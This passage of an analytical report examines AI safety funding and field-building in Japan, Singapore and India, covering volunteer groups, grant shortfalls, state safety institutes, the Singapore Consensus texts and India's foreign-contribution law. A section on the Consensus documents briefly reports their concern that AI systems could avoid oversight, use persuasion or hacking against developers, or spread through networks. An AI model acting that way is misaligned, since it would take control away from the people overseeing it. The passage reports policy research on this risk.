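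Rogers described ALIGN in its early days as a Japanese funding organisation, but it has not become a funder, and by 2026 it had almost no budget. In June 2024 Takahashi hoped to make AI safety a normal part of public debate, research and policy in Japan within 18 months. Two years later, Koskinen still thought politicians and the public had hardly heard of existential risk.

### A conference that moved to Oxford

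AI Safety Tokyo's most visible project was an annual conference, Technical AI Safety (TAIS), which it organised with Noeon Research, an AI company where Rogers worked. The first, in April 2024, had 105 in-person attendees and speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety. Most attendees lived in Japan, but most were not Japanese nationals, and only 20% were native speakers of Japanese, according to AI Safety Tokyo's *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*. The organisers had considered simultaneous translation but found it too expensive. They suspected that the English-language programme had put some Japanese speakers off, or that AI safety appealed more to migrants than to Japanese people.

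*Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* shows 203 registrations and a waiting list for the second conference, which was held on a single afternoon in April 2025. We can't compare that figure directly with the previous year's attendance, since some people who register don't attend. But there was clearly enough interest in Tokyo for a third conference.

The 2026 conference took place in Oxford instead, hosted by Noeon Research and a university institute. Koskinen attributes the move to money, saying Tokyo had no "funded ecosystem" to keep the event. Another possible reason is that Rogers had moved back to Britain in late 2024, and an annual event run mostly by two people may well move when one of them does. The two explanations are compatible, because a group with a salaried organiser in Tokyo would have depended less on where its founder lived.

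### Koskinen's count

In August 2026 Koskinen published the most detailed survey of AI safety work in Japan. He spent about 120 hours on it, collecting financial information and asking researchers about their grant applications. Several people who knew other parts of the community corrected his spreadsheet, which he made public. He is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, one of the groups that would benefit if a funder believed him, and he describes his figures as estimates by an interested party.

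| Group | People | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical research |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Technical research and governance |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly seminars, conferences |
| AI Alignment Network | 6 board members | Almost none | Panel talks for researchers |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | Public awareness of existential risk |
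| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teachers | About half a full-time post | Technical course |
| Other groups | About 25 volunteers | Almost none | Student groups, translation, events |

The rows add up to 104 people, but some people appear in more than one row. For example, an engineer who replied to Koskinen's post does research with Shiba AI Lab and also teaches the technical course. Koskinen puts paid staff at 2.5 full-time equivalents, but the table accounts for only about 1.5. AGI Hub's only employee earns $15,000 a year, well under half of Koskinen's figure for the average salary of a mid-career researcher in Japan. Even so, these groups held about 80 events in the year before his survey.

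People close to Koskinen submitted between 20 and 25 grant applications in 2026, and the only successes were tiny grants for event venues. This is a small number of applications from one circle of acquaintances. If each application for a salary or a project had a one-in-ten chance, 20 of them would all fail about 12% of the time. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, when money was easier to get. The Japanese results look poor by comparison, but they don't show whether the applications were weak, the funders were unfamiliar with Japan, or hardly anyone was getting money that year.

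Koskinen's best-known figure is a funding gap of $2.1 million for 2027. This is the difference between what the organisations expect to have and what they would need for the expansion plan he considers most effective, with about 44 full-time posts instead of 2.5. The minimum needed to fix the most pressing operational problems is $426,000.

His arithmetic is also slightly optimistic. He puts the full cost of a mid-career researcher in Japan at about $60,000 a year, roughly half the cost of an entry-level one in the United States. At that price, 41.5 additional posts would cost about $2.5 million, so some of the new staff would have to be junior or start partway through the year. AI engineers who could work for a foreign company in Tokyo might not accept an average researcher's salary. But even if the true cost were twice as high, it would be less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects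 to spend on catastrophic risks in 2026.

Funders' records mostly support his account. Coefficient Giving mentions the Tokyo group in its call for applications, but AI Safety Tokyo said in an update after the 2025 conference that Open Philanthropy had never funded it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table up to 2023 lists no Japanese projects.

The records also show that Japan was not always so short of foreign money. Three funders paid for the 2023 conference, the part-time organisers and the translators. Koskinen himself mentions that researchers in Japan won grants in earlier years, usually for six to twelve months. There may have been other grants, since 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked it not to publish reports on theirs.

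AI Safety Tokyo wrote in a 2025 update that it lacked people with time and energy for big projects more than it lacked money. It added that money can buy people's time, and that it could run bootcamps and retreats if it could pay one person to work full-time. Its disagreement with Koskinen is therefore smaller than it first appears, though the group was asking for far less, with one salary rather than 44.

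### Why applications fail or never get written

Koskinen asked people why their applications had failed or why they had never applied. He ranks five reasons by how often he heard them.

The most common problem was time. Getting a grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours in total, spread over months when the researcher also has research to do. Koskinen's total is far higher than Coefficient Giving's estimate of 20 hours, probably because it includes the unsuccessful applications that come before a successful one.

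The odds also discourage many people from applying. They expect to need ten or more attempts to find out whether anyone is interested, and they have watched friends fail. Funders' lists of rejected applications are therefore a poor guide to demand in Japan.

Many people also know of only two funders, Coefficient Giving and the now-closed Long-Term Future Fund, and some do not know that foreign funding exists. Better information in Japanese would be a fairly inexpensive way to help.

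The fourth reason is that some plans are not good enough yet. Volunteers who want to work full-time often have no clear research plan and no spare time to develop one. A funder who turned them down may have been right. Koskinen deserves some credit for including this reason, since it counts against his own appeal.

Finally, some people cannot legally or practically accept foreign grants because of their visa, taxes or bank, and no Japanese organisation has been available to accept the money for them. Rogers's experience in 2023 confirms that this happens. It's the least common of the five reasons, but the hardest for applicants to overcome through their own effort.

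Koskinen proposes a Japanese non-profit for regranting. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications, but if each applied once to a local body, which then applied to the five funders, the total would be 25. The local body could also act as a receiving charity, help people improve their plans, and keep a reserve so that a researcher's job doesn't end when a grant does. Volunteers have already started on the paperwork.

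The plan would save a lot of time, but five rejections would leave all 20 people without money. In a community this small, whoever ran the fund would also be judging friends' applications. Foreign donors would have to decide whether the fund's knowledge of Japan was worth that conflict of interest.

Koskinen knows of about a dozen researchers who came to Japan from abroad, worked independently for around six months, found no funding and left the field. Some of them had already completed selective training programmes elsewhere. He has talked to about a third of the community, so he thinks the real number is two to four times higher.

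### The state institute's $56 million

The Japan AI Safety Institute came out of international diplomacy. J-AISI (2025) traces it to the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on principles for AI developers in 2023, and to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the institute, and it opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body under the trade ministry and the Digital Agency. There is no sign that the volunteer groups had any part in creating it.

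The institute received 380 million yen (about $2.4 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and 8.8 billion yen (about $56 million) in the 2025 one. That is 23 times as much, though supplementary budgets come on top of regular ones and may not be repeated. In December 2025 the government planned to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The institute had 31 people in April 2026, some of whom also had other jobs, and the prime minister wants about 200.

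Koskinen's $2.1 million would be less than 4% of that budget, but the institute has no grant programme. Public money for outside research on AI safety goes through other government schemes, which commission projects or subsidise computing power and are meant for companies and consortia. The institute must also document and report its payments so thoroughly that a small contract is hardly worth the effort.

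According to Koskinen, the institute's mandate matters as much as its procedures. The trade ministry wants Japan to attract investment in AI and expects the institute to help create the conditions for it. Several of the institute's leaders are also executives at large technology companies, and many of its staff are on loan from companies and ministries and have little interest in catastrophic risk. These are Koskinen's impressions, and he has tried and failed to get money from the institute, but he has talked to people who work there, and AI Safety Tokyo has held events with it.

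The institute's work so far fits his description. The contents page of J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists evaluation methods and guides first among the institute's key activities. The institute has also released an open-source testing tool and signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, but by August 2026 it had not published an evaluation of any frontier model. Koskinen credits it with making Japan a neutral party that both China and the United States might talk to.

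Some of the institute's money reaches the community indirectly. The engineer who replied to Koskinen in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* (2026) works for a Tokyo start-up that the institute and the Cabinet Office have hired to build a testing environment for frontier models. He agrees with the principles of effective altruism, teaches AI safety to more than 20 students in Tokyo, and volunteers for PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI. The institute's contract with his employer therefore helps support someone who does much of what a field-building grant would pay for.

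He agrees with Koskinen about the bureaucracy but not about the remedy. He thinks Japan lacks a strategy. The institute has not said which problems it is especially well placed to solve, so in his view a talented researcher has no reason to move there, even for a good salary, and more money would change nothing until that is settled. This goes too far, because people can teach a course or organise a conference without a national strategy, and the volunteers have already done both. His argument is stronger for the 35 researchers Koskinen wants to hire, because a funder could reasonably ask why they should work in Tokyo.

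### Foreigners, imported courses and the Japanese public

AI Safety Tokyo exists because a foreigner was willing to work unpaid, and its conference drew mostly foreigners. Many of the community's courses also come from abroad. TARA Tokyo teaches the curriculum of ARENA, a technical training programme from London, and struggles to find students, partly because Japan has few English-speaking student groups. Other volunteers lead discussions for BlueDot, which Good Ventures helps fund. Western donors therefore subsidise AI safety teaching in Japan even when they make no grants there.

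ALIGN is the main exception. Japanese scientists lead it, and in July 2024 it launched an introductory alignment course in Japanese. Takahashi called it the first in Japanese, although EA Japan had already run a Japanese study group on AI safety in 2023. He may have meant something more formal, or the two groups may not have been fully aware of each other's work, even though both were small, were in the same city and had overlapping members.

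The number of people involved in AI safety in Japan grew considerably between 2023 and 2026, and grants can explain only a small part of this growth. Rogers had an incentive to claim credit for it, because he was trying to sell his certificate, but he wrote that language models had "exploded" in 2023 and made safety a global priority. Foreign funding helped people meet and paid to translate some of what they read, but it did not pay most of the people who got involved.

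Koskinen says that ordinary people and politicians have hardly heard of existential risk from AI. The engineer is more hopeful, and points to a major newspaper that put a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on its front page. That shows editors considered the incident important, but opinion polls are a better test of whether the public worries about extinction.

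Koskinen thinks many Japanese decision-makers would like to learn more but have too little to read in Japanese. Persuading the Cabinet Office or the institute would take many private meetings, and nobody he knows will do that as a volunteer, although some would for pay. Volunteers can keep an evening seminar going, but officials meet during the day, when the volunteers are at work.

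## Singapore: a government programme and a hub funded from abroad

In Singapore, officials and people who depend on foreign grants have written documents together and spoken on the same panels. The government had funded a research centre, held an international conference on AI and named a national AI safety institute before any Singaporean AI safety group appeared in the public lists of Western grants.

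### A small movement and a busy government

The local effective altruism group, EA Singapore, once had a full-time organiser. By late 2023 volunteers ran it, and its main activities were a WhatsApp chat, monthly socials and one-to-one meetings on request. There was also a student group at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and an interest group on AI safety. Much of the professional work connected to the movement concerned farm animals and meat substitutes. Singapore hosted a regional effective altruism conference, EAGxSingapore, in September 2022, but the next one in the region was in Manila.

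The government's spending began a month after that conference, before ChatGPT was released, and for a different reason. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital economy, gave $50 million to a new Digital Trust Centre from October 2022. The Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, was to develop technology that helps people trust digital services, let businesses try out new ways of sharing data, and train 100 researchers. In 2024 the government made the Centre its AI safety institute, with IMDA in charge of policy and international contacts.

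Singaporean officials were also used to thinking about distant risks. The civil service has a foresight unit, the Centre for Strategic Futures. At least one effective altruist has wondered online whether the centre could help Western and Asian longtermists understand each other.

| Date | Government | Effective altruists and foreign-funded groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Grant to the Digital Trust Centre (October) | EAGxSingapore (September) |
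| 2023 | First Singapore Conference on AI (December) | Volunteers running EA Singapore |
| 2024 | Centre becomes the AI safety institute | – |
| 2025 | Second conference (April), first Singapore Consensus (May) | First Survival and Flourishing Fund grant to the Singapore AI Safety Hub |
| 2026 | Scientific exchange (May), second Consensus | Larger grants, FAR.AI's office (July), the Hub's fellowship (September) |

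Public money far exceeds the known foreign philanthropy, though the two are hard to compare. The Centre's $50 million is presumably in Singapore dollars, or about US$35 million at the time, and AI safety is only one of its subjects. If a tenth of the grant went to AI safety, that would be US$3.5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended US$1.97 million for Singaporean groups, a third of it in matching pledges. Both sums are tiny beside public-sector commitments to AI since 2024, which The Next Web's *OpenAI plants its first overseas applied-AI lab in Singapore* puts at more than $7 billion.

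### What the grants to the Hub paid for

The launch party of the Singapore AI Safety Hub drew 112 people, slightly more than Tokyo's first AI safety conference, though an evening party takes less commitment to attend. Five members gave short talks about their work at Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research, The Future Society and PlethorAI, so the Hub began at least partly as a place for people who already had jobs in the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported three of these employers by 2024.

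The Hub has also tried to reach newcomers. It held the *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore* with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and 91 people attended. The organisers invited graduates of BlueDot's courses and anyone "just curious" about AI policy. Some of these guests may have started to worry about AI that evening, but we can't know how many from attendance alone.

Impact Academy Limited, which also runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, was the receiving charity for the Hub's 2025 grant of $300,000 and the $36,000 matching pledge. The Hub probably could not have received the money itself because, according to business records on scam.sg, it had no company of its own until 29 December 2025. Tallinn had given Impact Academy $72,000 for general support in 2024, but it is unclear whether any of that money helped to start the Hub.

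The stated purpose of the 2025 grant was only "general support", but a job advertisement from September 2025, Singapore AI Safety Hub's *Executive Director*, indicates the likely costs. The Hub wanted a full-time director to start a residency for visiting experts, bring existing training courses to Singapore, raise funds, and manage a small team and the office. The director's salary and the rent could easily have used up most of the $300,000 in about a year. The director was also meant to make the Hub a "trusted source of advice" on AI governance. The advertisement refers to "frontier AI risks" but mentions neither effective altruism nor extinction.

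In 2026 the Fund's support for the Hub almost tripled, to $970,000, but more than half of this was a matching pledge, so the Hub also needs other donors. The Astralis Foundation is probably one of them. Neo Research, the Fund's other Singaporean grantee that year, seems to have grown out of the Hub's early membership. Clement Neo spoke at the launch party as a member of Apart Research, and took part in a government conference in 2026 under the name "Neo Research (SASH)"; SASH is the Hub's abbreviation.

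The Hub's main new programme in 2026 was *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, from 21 September to 4 December. It offered each fellow a mentor, housing, travel and a stipend of 5,000 Singapore dollars a month. Each project could also receive up to US$30,000 for computing. The mentors came from NUS, Oxford, FAR.AI and two Chinese universities, among other places, and the research topics included loss of control.

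Applicants needed a record of strong technical work and a "genuine interest in steering AI development toward good outcomes". Fellows from elsewhere had to move to Singapore. A programme with these requirements mostly gives time and colleagues to people who already care about the problem. It may still spread their concern to Singaporeans who share an office with them or come to their talks.

### Why FAR.AI opened an office there

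FAR.AI opened its first office outside the United States in Singapore on 30 July 2026. Funders had committed more than $30 million to it in 2025, with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Tallinn had backed FAR.AI since its first year, giving $4.1 million in 2022 and 2023. FAR.AI would probably not exist without these donors.

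But they do not seem to have chosen the location. When FAR.AI announced the funding in January 2026, it planned to double its research staff to more than 30 and hold some of its workshops in Asia. It also planned a governance team to work with AI safety institutes and policymakers in Britain, the United States and the European Union. The announcement did not mention an Asian office.

The press release *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) attributes the choice of location to Singapore's "technical ambition, institutional depth, and serious commitment to responsible AI". Relationships with the government mattered too. FAR.AI had held events with IMDA, worked with the Cyber Security Agency on a discussion paper about AI agents, and begun research with Mohan Kankanhalli, a professor at NUS. At least one FAR.AI employee was a member of the Hub when it launched.

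The government publicly offered joint work and its endorsement. IMDA and FAR.AI are testing how persuasive chatbots are and how this might affect vulnerable users. Officials from IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency praised the new office in the press release, which mentions no grant, tax relief or free premises. The Economic Development Board, the agency that attracts foreign companies, republished the announcement on its website. It may have helped in other ways, but a non-profit whose donors have just committed $30 million might not need a subsidy.

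Access to regulators may well have been worth more to FAR.AI than money. A researcher who finds dangerous behaviour in a chatbot wants someone with authority to act on it, and in Singapore that person may be a partner in the project. OpenAI also chose Singapore that year, for its first applied-AI laboratory abroad, and committed $235 million to it.

### Who drafted the official texts

The government organised its first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), held from 4 to 6 December 2023, with the Topos Institute, an American non-profit that builds software for collaborative modelling. Topos depended partly on money from Tallinn, who had long worried about human extinction. He had given it at least $1.57 million between late 2021 and mid-2023, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These grants were for general support, and nothing suggests that he had the conference in mind.

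Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024) describes how the conference worked. Two people from Topos directed it with Singapore's chief AI officer and another senior official. The 42 delegates came from universities, non-profits and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They proposed 170 questions about AI and reduced them to 12 through debate and informal votes, then wrote a 74-page report in three days. The organisers knew that some delegates worried about short-term social harms and others about a "grand existential threat". They designed the discussions to get delegates out of their usual arguments.

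The resulting list suggests that neither camp dominated. Singapore Ministry of Communications and Information's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023) includes questions on education, disinformation and scientific discovery. One of the 12 is about how to reduce "catastrophic risks and ongoing harms", with the caveat that opinions differ on their severity and likelihood. Two others cover human values and safety testing. The foreword to Singapore Ministry of Communications and Information's *The SCAI Questions* (2023) says the questions do not necessarily represent the organisers' views.

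The second conference, on 26 April 2025, dealt only with AI safety. It came two months after a summit in Paris where the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration on AI. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025), he said Paris had given the false impression that people disagree about AI safety, and that the Singapore government had been "clever" to show otherwise.

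More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to the resulting document, the first Singapore Consensus, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025). A committee of eight scientists drafted it, and the participants then discussed and corrected the draft. Four of the eight worked at institutions or groups with money from Tallinn. Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj were at Mila, a research institute in Montreal that had received $4 million from Tallinn in 2024. Tegmark's group at MIT had received $223,000, and Tallinn had also supported a collaboration with Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The other four were Dawn Song of Berkeley, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University, and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

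At least 12 of the about 105 individual contributors came from independent organisations listed in the Fund's grants table, including FAR.AI, the Hub and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eight worked for the Singapore government or its AI safety institute, and many of the others came from companies, universities and foreign governments. Two of the five writing coordinators were IMDA officials, so the government could influence the wording directly.

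In 2026 organisations outside the government took on more of the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists three lead writers, from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise. IMDA shared the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, but it supplied four of the secretariat's seven members, and an IMDA official sat on the steering committee. The contributors included four people from the Hub and Neo Research, and Tallinn, listed under the Future of Life Institute. By this point a major donor, several of his grantees and the officials they hoped to advise were all working on the same text.

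### Extinction and loss of control in the texts

The 2025 Consensus mentions extinction only by quoting the 2023 Statement on AI Risk in its section on loss of control, and its participants did not jointly declare that AI threatens human survival. The Consensus uses the quotation to illustrate how much experts disagree, in a passage explaining that some consider loss of control implausible and others consider it likely. Song and colleagues conclude from this disagreement that researchers need better evidence and methods for assessing the risk.

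The document defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might hand over control gradually, or AI systems might undermine it to pursue their own goals. It therefore recommends measuring both whether a system has the necessary abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and avoiding oversight, and how often it uses them against its developers' wishes. According to the document, AI systems could not yet escape control in this way as of 2025.

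The corresponding section in 2026 no longer quotes the Statement and has moved away from the extinction-risk framing, but it has stronger warnings about loss of control, one of the ways in which extinction might happen, and gives it more space. Bengio and colleagues report "credible fears" among scientists that some AI systems could soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. They add that people might deliberately release highly independent systems. They still consider current abilities insufficient for a full loss of control. Loss of control is now one of seven areas in a summary for policymakers, which calls for clear red lines.

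Both documents also present safety as good for business. Their introductions say that a trusted ecosystem helps people "embrace AI with confidence" and leaves the most room for innovation. In *Strengthening global AI safety*, IMDA's representatives also emphasise usefulness, describing the aim of the first Consensus as a practical, shared research agenda.

The government's other statements are closer to this commercial argument than to the warnings. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told the 2026 conference that Singapore wanted to be a trusted global hub for AI, Indiplomacy reported. The government's *NAIS update*, a 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, also aims to make the country a "trusted hub for open exchange". IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange* uses language closer to the researchers' when it calls for AI to remain "aligned with human intentions",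 but that phrase could equally describe a chatbot that follows instructions.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's tests show what officials consider urgent. The institute studies whether safeguards work in Asian languages, whether AI agents leak private data, and whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. In one project, the institute and its Korean counterpart gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. Some agents completed their task but mishandled sensitive data. This finding is useful to a bank that wants to deploy an agent, but it provides little evidence about whether a future system would resist being shut down.

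### Who influenced whom

The dates suggest that the government's interest drew the donors. The Digital Trust Centre, the first conference and the safety institute all came before the Hub's first known grant, and FAR.AI's office followed several joint projects with officials. The Hub's advertisement for a director also mentions "growing institutional interest". A large local movement cannot explain the grants, since volunteers were running EA Singapore and few people in Southeast Asia answered the EA Survey.

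Still, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table does not give its evaluators' reasons, and they may have just trusted the applicants. Singapore's use of English must have helped, because the Hub's founders could write applications and hold events without the translation costs that troubled organisers in Tokyo.

There is also good evidence that people with Western funding influenced the government's documents. They helped direct the 2023 conference, prepared much of the 2025 draft and shared the secretariat in 2026. Yet the government invited them, and much of what they wrote about loss of control came from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs and 33 governments backed. Loss of control would probably have appeared in the Consensus even if Tallinn had never made a grant to Mila. The grant also cannot explain why Bengio signed the Statement on AI Risk,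 because he signed it in 2023, a year before the grant.

The influence on public spending looks weaker. The Centre's budget predates the conferences, and its published tests mostly cover problems that users and companies already face. A government that wants to be a "neutral hub" (Damazo-Santos, 2025, *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table*) gains from hosting worried scientists whether or not its officials share the worry. Ministers and civil servants may be more concerned in private than in their texts, but the donors' grantees have not made extinction a theme of official policy.

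The chatbot study by IMDA and FAR.AI, for example, suits both sides. IMDA presents it as a way to protect vulnerable users, while both versions of the Consensus list persuasion among the abilities that could help an AI system escape human control. IMDA can support the research without sharing the fear of catastrophe that led some of FAR.AI's donors to pay for it.

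## India: small groups, a large summit and limits on foreign money

An Indian non-profit needs approval from the home ministry before it can accept a foreign grant. The ministry tightened its rules in June 2026, four months after Delhi hosted the fourth of the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. But effective-altruist donors had given Indian AI safety groups very little even before the rules changed, while one of those donors spent millions of dollars to address air pollution in India.

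### The groups and who paid for them

EA India, the national effective altruism group, was organised full-time for about a year, from February 2022 to January 2023. Its first conference, EAGxIndia, followed in 2023. *Join us at EAGxIndia 2024 in Bengaluru on 19–20 October 2024* (2024) reports that 163 people attended, 70% of them from India. By December 2025 the organisers expected 300 people in Delhi, according to *EAGxIndia 2025* (2025).

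The Centre for Effective Altruism helps fund these conferences. *EAGxIndia 2026* (2026) puts the cost of the movement's conferences at $500 to $2,000 per person, with regional ones like India's at the lower end. At $500 per person, a conference for 300 people would cost $150,000. Only part of that would count as AI safety spending, because the programme also covers public health, animal welfare and careers.

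About 360 people belonged to EA India's WhatsApp community in early 2026. The 2019 EA Survey had fewer than 30 respondents in India and China combined, though joining a chat group takes less commitment than calling oneself an effective altruist. In *Inside EA India signals from a community survey*, the conference organisers count about 25 active organisations across all causes. AI safety and governance was the most popular choice of conference topic in their questionnaire, at 58%, though they received only 60 responses. More than half of those who answered a question about barriers mentioned the lack of relevant jobs and fellowships in India, and almost half mentioned the lack of donor groups.

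Foreign money has also paid for at least one person to work on AI safety in particular. An AI alignment coordinator for India had a community-building grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism and was trying to raise more money for a residency programme.

Impact Academy, a non-profit that trains people to work on catastrophic risks, had far more money. According to its *Brief Theory of Change and Plans*, it had more than $3 million to set itself up and run its next projects in 2023. One of these was an Indian edition of Future Academy, a six-month course that Vilhelm Skoglund, Sebastian Schmidt and Lowe Lundin had run for 21 students and young professionals before founding Impact Academy that February.

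The plan names Open Philanthropy as a backer of the original course but does not list the donors behind the $3 million. Open Philanthropy gave $62,000 to "Stiftelsen Impact Academy" for a programme to introduce promising people to effective altruism and related ideas. This recipient was almost certainly registered in Scandinavia, since "stiftelsen" means "the foundation" in the Scandinavian languages. A separate body, Impact Academy Limited, received the first grant for Singapore's AI safety hub. Its name does not show where it was registered, because British, Singaporean and Indian companies can all be "Limited".

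Impact Academy's main Indian project was Axiom Futures, which began its first fellowship in June 2024. For two months, fellows worked full-time on a research project with mentors from AI safety organisations. Axiom Futures offered them a stipend, housing and office space in Bangalore, and a week in London. The fellowship was for aspiring alignment researchers, most of whom presumably cared about the problem already. Axiom Futures also ran a part-time course that summer, which was more likely to create concern. Its *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* (2024) invited students of law, economics and public policy as well as engineers, and promised to teach them the basics.

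Impact Academy advertised a 2025 fellowship for scientists and engineers from anywhere in the world. Its announcement, *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship*, describes in-person placements of three to six months at leading AI safety organisations. For an Indian fellow, this could easily mean leaving the country. That may be good for the research, but a job in Bangalore would do more for a discussion group there.

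AI Safety India has had no such backing. Its founder, Aditya Raj, had already started an effective altruism group at the National Institute of Technology in Agartala, in India's north-east. In April 2025 AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1)* (2025) invited applications for the group's first free online course. Volunteers ran the group and paid its costs themselves.

On the platform Manifund, Raj asked for at least $6,710 and ideally $61,710, but his appeal, *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, raised nothing. The budget may be part of the reason, since it included $3,000, almost half the minimum request, for two competing video-call services. But a donor who liked the team could have paid for only one. Raj lists several foreign courses among his qualifications, including three from BlueDot, so Western donors had probably subsidised his training even though none funded his group.

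Open Philanthropy's only known AI safety grant to an Indian institution was for $7,000, slightly more than Raj's minimum request. It supported "Responsible and Safe AI Systems", a course taught by Ponnurangam Kumaraguru at a technical institute in Hyderabad. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for courses on subjects relevant to its grantmaking, according to its *International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad AI Systems Course*. A professor can do quite a lot with $7,000 when the university already provides his salary and classroom.

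### How the law treats a foreign grant

The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, or FCRA, governs donations from abroad. India passed the first version in 1976, replaced it in 2010 and tightened it considerably in 2020. *FCRA* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau, describes two ways for an organisation to accept foreign money. The organisation can register with the home ministry once it has operated for at least three years, or it can ask for prior permission for a single, defined project.

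In both cases the money must first arrive in a designated account at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi. The organisation can then move it to other accounts, but must spend it on the purposes it declared. It may spend no more than 20% of the foreign money it receives in a year on administrative costs, a limit that was 50% until 2020.

Since 2020 India has also barred the recipient from passing the money on to another organisation, so a regranting body like the one Koskinen proposes for Japan could not work there. The ban also prevents an informal group from receiving foreign money through a charity. An established charity could perhaps hire the organisers and run the project itself, if its registration covers that kind of work.

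Every year, the organisation files audited accounts that name its donors. A registration lasts five years, and the ministry reviews the organisation before renewing it.

The rules of 22 June 2026 added substantially to these limits. According to *India's FCRA Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), a guide from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), an organisation must now choose its work from a list of 105 activities in five categories: religious, cultural, economic, educational and social. It must also name the states where it operates, and get approval before adding an activity or a state. Organisations that are already registered have until 21 June 2027 to choose their activities and name their states.

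The new rules also ordinarily make an organisation ineligible if a foreign citizen holds a leading position, unless the central government gives specific permission or the person has official Indian-origin status. The organisation may publish research and reports on its impact, but not political commentary, news or reporting on current affairs. It must tell the ministry about its own and its leaders' publications and social media accounts. If the money came through an intermediary, the organisation must give the ultimate donor's name, address and email.

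### A grant of $200,000

Suppose four people in Bangalore set up a non-profit in early 2025 to teach AI safety to engineering students and do some research. In late 2026, an American foundation offers them $200,000 for a year.

The four have not yet operated for three years, so they cannot register and must apply for prior permission. They have to describe the project, identify themselves and choose their activities from the list. Teaching probably belongs under education. Research is less certain because science is not one of the five categories, but the Press Information Bureau includes laboratories, research institutions and academic collaborations among the things foreign money can support. If one of the four is British and sits on the board, they will probably have to replace her on it.

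Their budget might look like this.

| Item | Cost | Likely to count as administration |
|---|---|---|
| Director | $30,000 | Yes |
| Rent and utilities | $12,000 | Yes |
| Accountant and lawyer | $8,000 | Yes |
| Teachers and researchers | $90,000 | No |
| Computing and events | $60,000 | No |

Administration comes to $50,000, or 25%, which is $10,000 over the limit. They could ask an Indian donor for the difference, move to a cheaper office or pay the director less. The fine for exceeding the limit is 1 million rupees (very roughly $10,000) or 5% of the excess.

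The limit is especially awkward for a small group, whose director may teach four days a week and do the accounts on the fifth. Human Rights Watch and seven other organisations argue in a joint statement that the salary of anyone the new rules define as a key functionary will count as administration. If so, the director's whole salary would count, and would use up three-quarters of the allowance, no matter how much of the week the director spent teaching.

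The foundation may also have to pay in instalments. Under prior permission, the group must spend 75% of one instalment and pass a government field inquiry before it can receive the next. The Press Information Bureau says this applies to large contributions, and officials might not consider $200,000 large. But if the foundation pays $100,000 at a time, the group will spend about $16,700 a month and reach 75% after four and a half months. It will then have $25,000 left, enough for six weeks. If the inquiry takes three months, the group will have to borrow money or leave the teachers unpaid.

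ICNL warns that a donor's right to approve parts of a programme could count as control over the organisation, which might make the donor a key functionary too. It is unclear whether officials will read the definition so broadly, but a cautious foundation might give up some of its usual oversight or fund a group in another country instead.

The last difficulty is the group's publications. A technical paper on how to detect deception in language models should be fine. A newsletter about a new model from OpenAI might count as news, and an article criticising the government's AI policy might count as political commentary. Many AI safety groups elsewhere publish both newsletters and policy criticism. The director would also have to report any personal blog.

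An older, registered organisation could receive the full $200,000 at once instead of in instalments, but the other rules would still apply.

### The case for the law and the case against it

The government mainly argues that citizens should know who pays for attempts to influence public life. Officials also worry that foreign money could affect elections, public order or national security. The Press Information Bureau argues that the law is hardly a ban, since about 16,200 organisations received some 230 billion rupees (roughly $2.7 billion) from abroad in 2024–25. It attributes many cancelled registrations to missed returns and other administrative failures.

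The bureau also compares the Act to laws on foreign influence in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. This comparison is weaker because, by the bureau's summary, those laws mostly concern people who try to influence politics or government for a foreign principal, while India's law also covers a charity that uses an American donation to buy library books. The bureau quotes the British government's assurance that registering in Britain does not require approval of activities, and says India's system follows the same principle. But Indian organisations now need approval before adding an activity.

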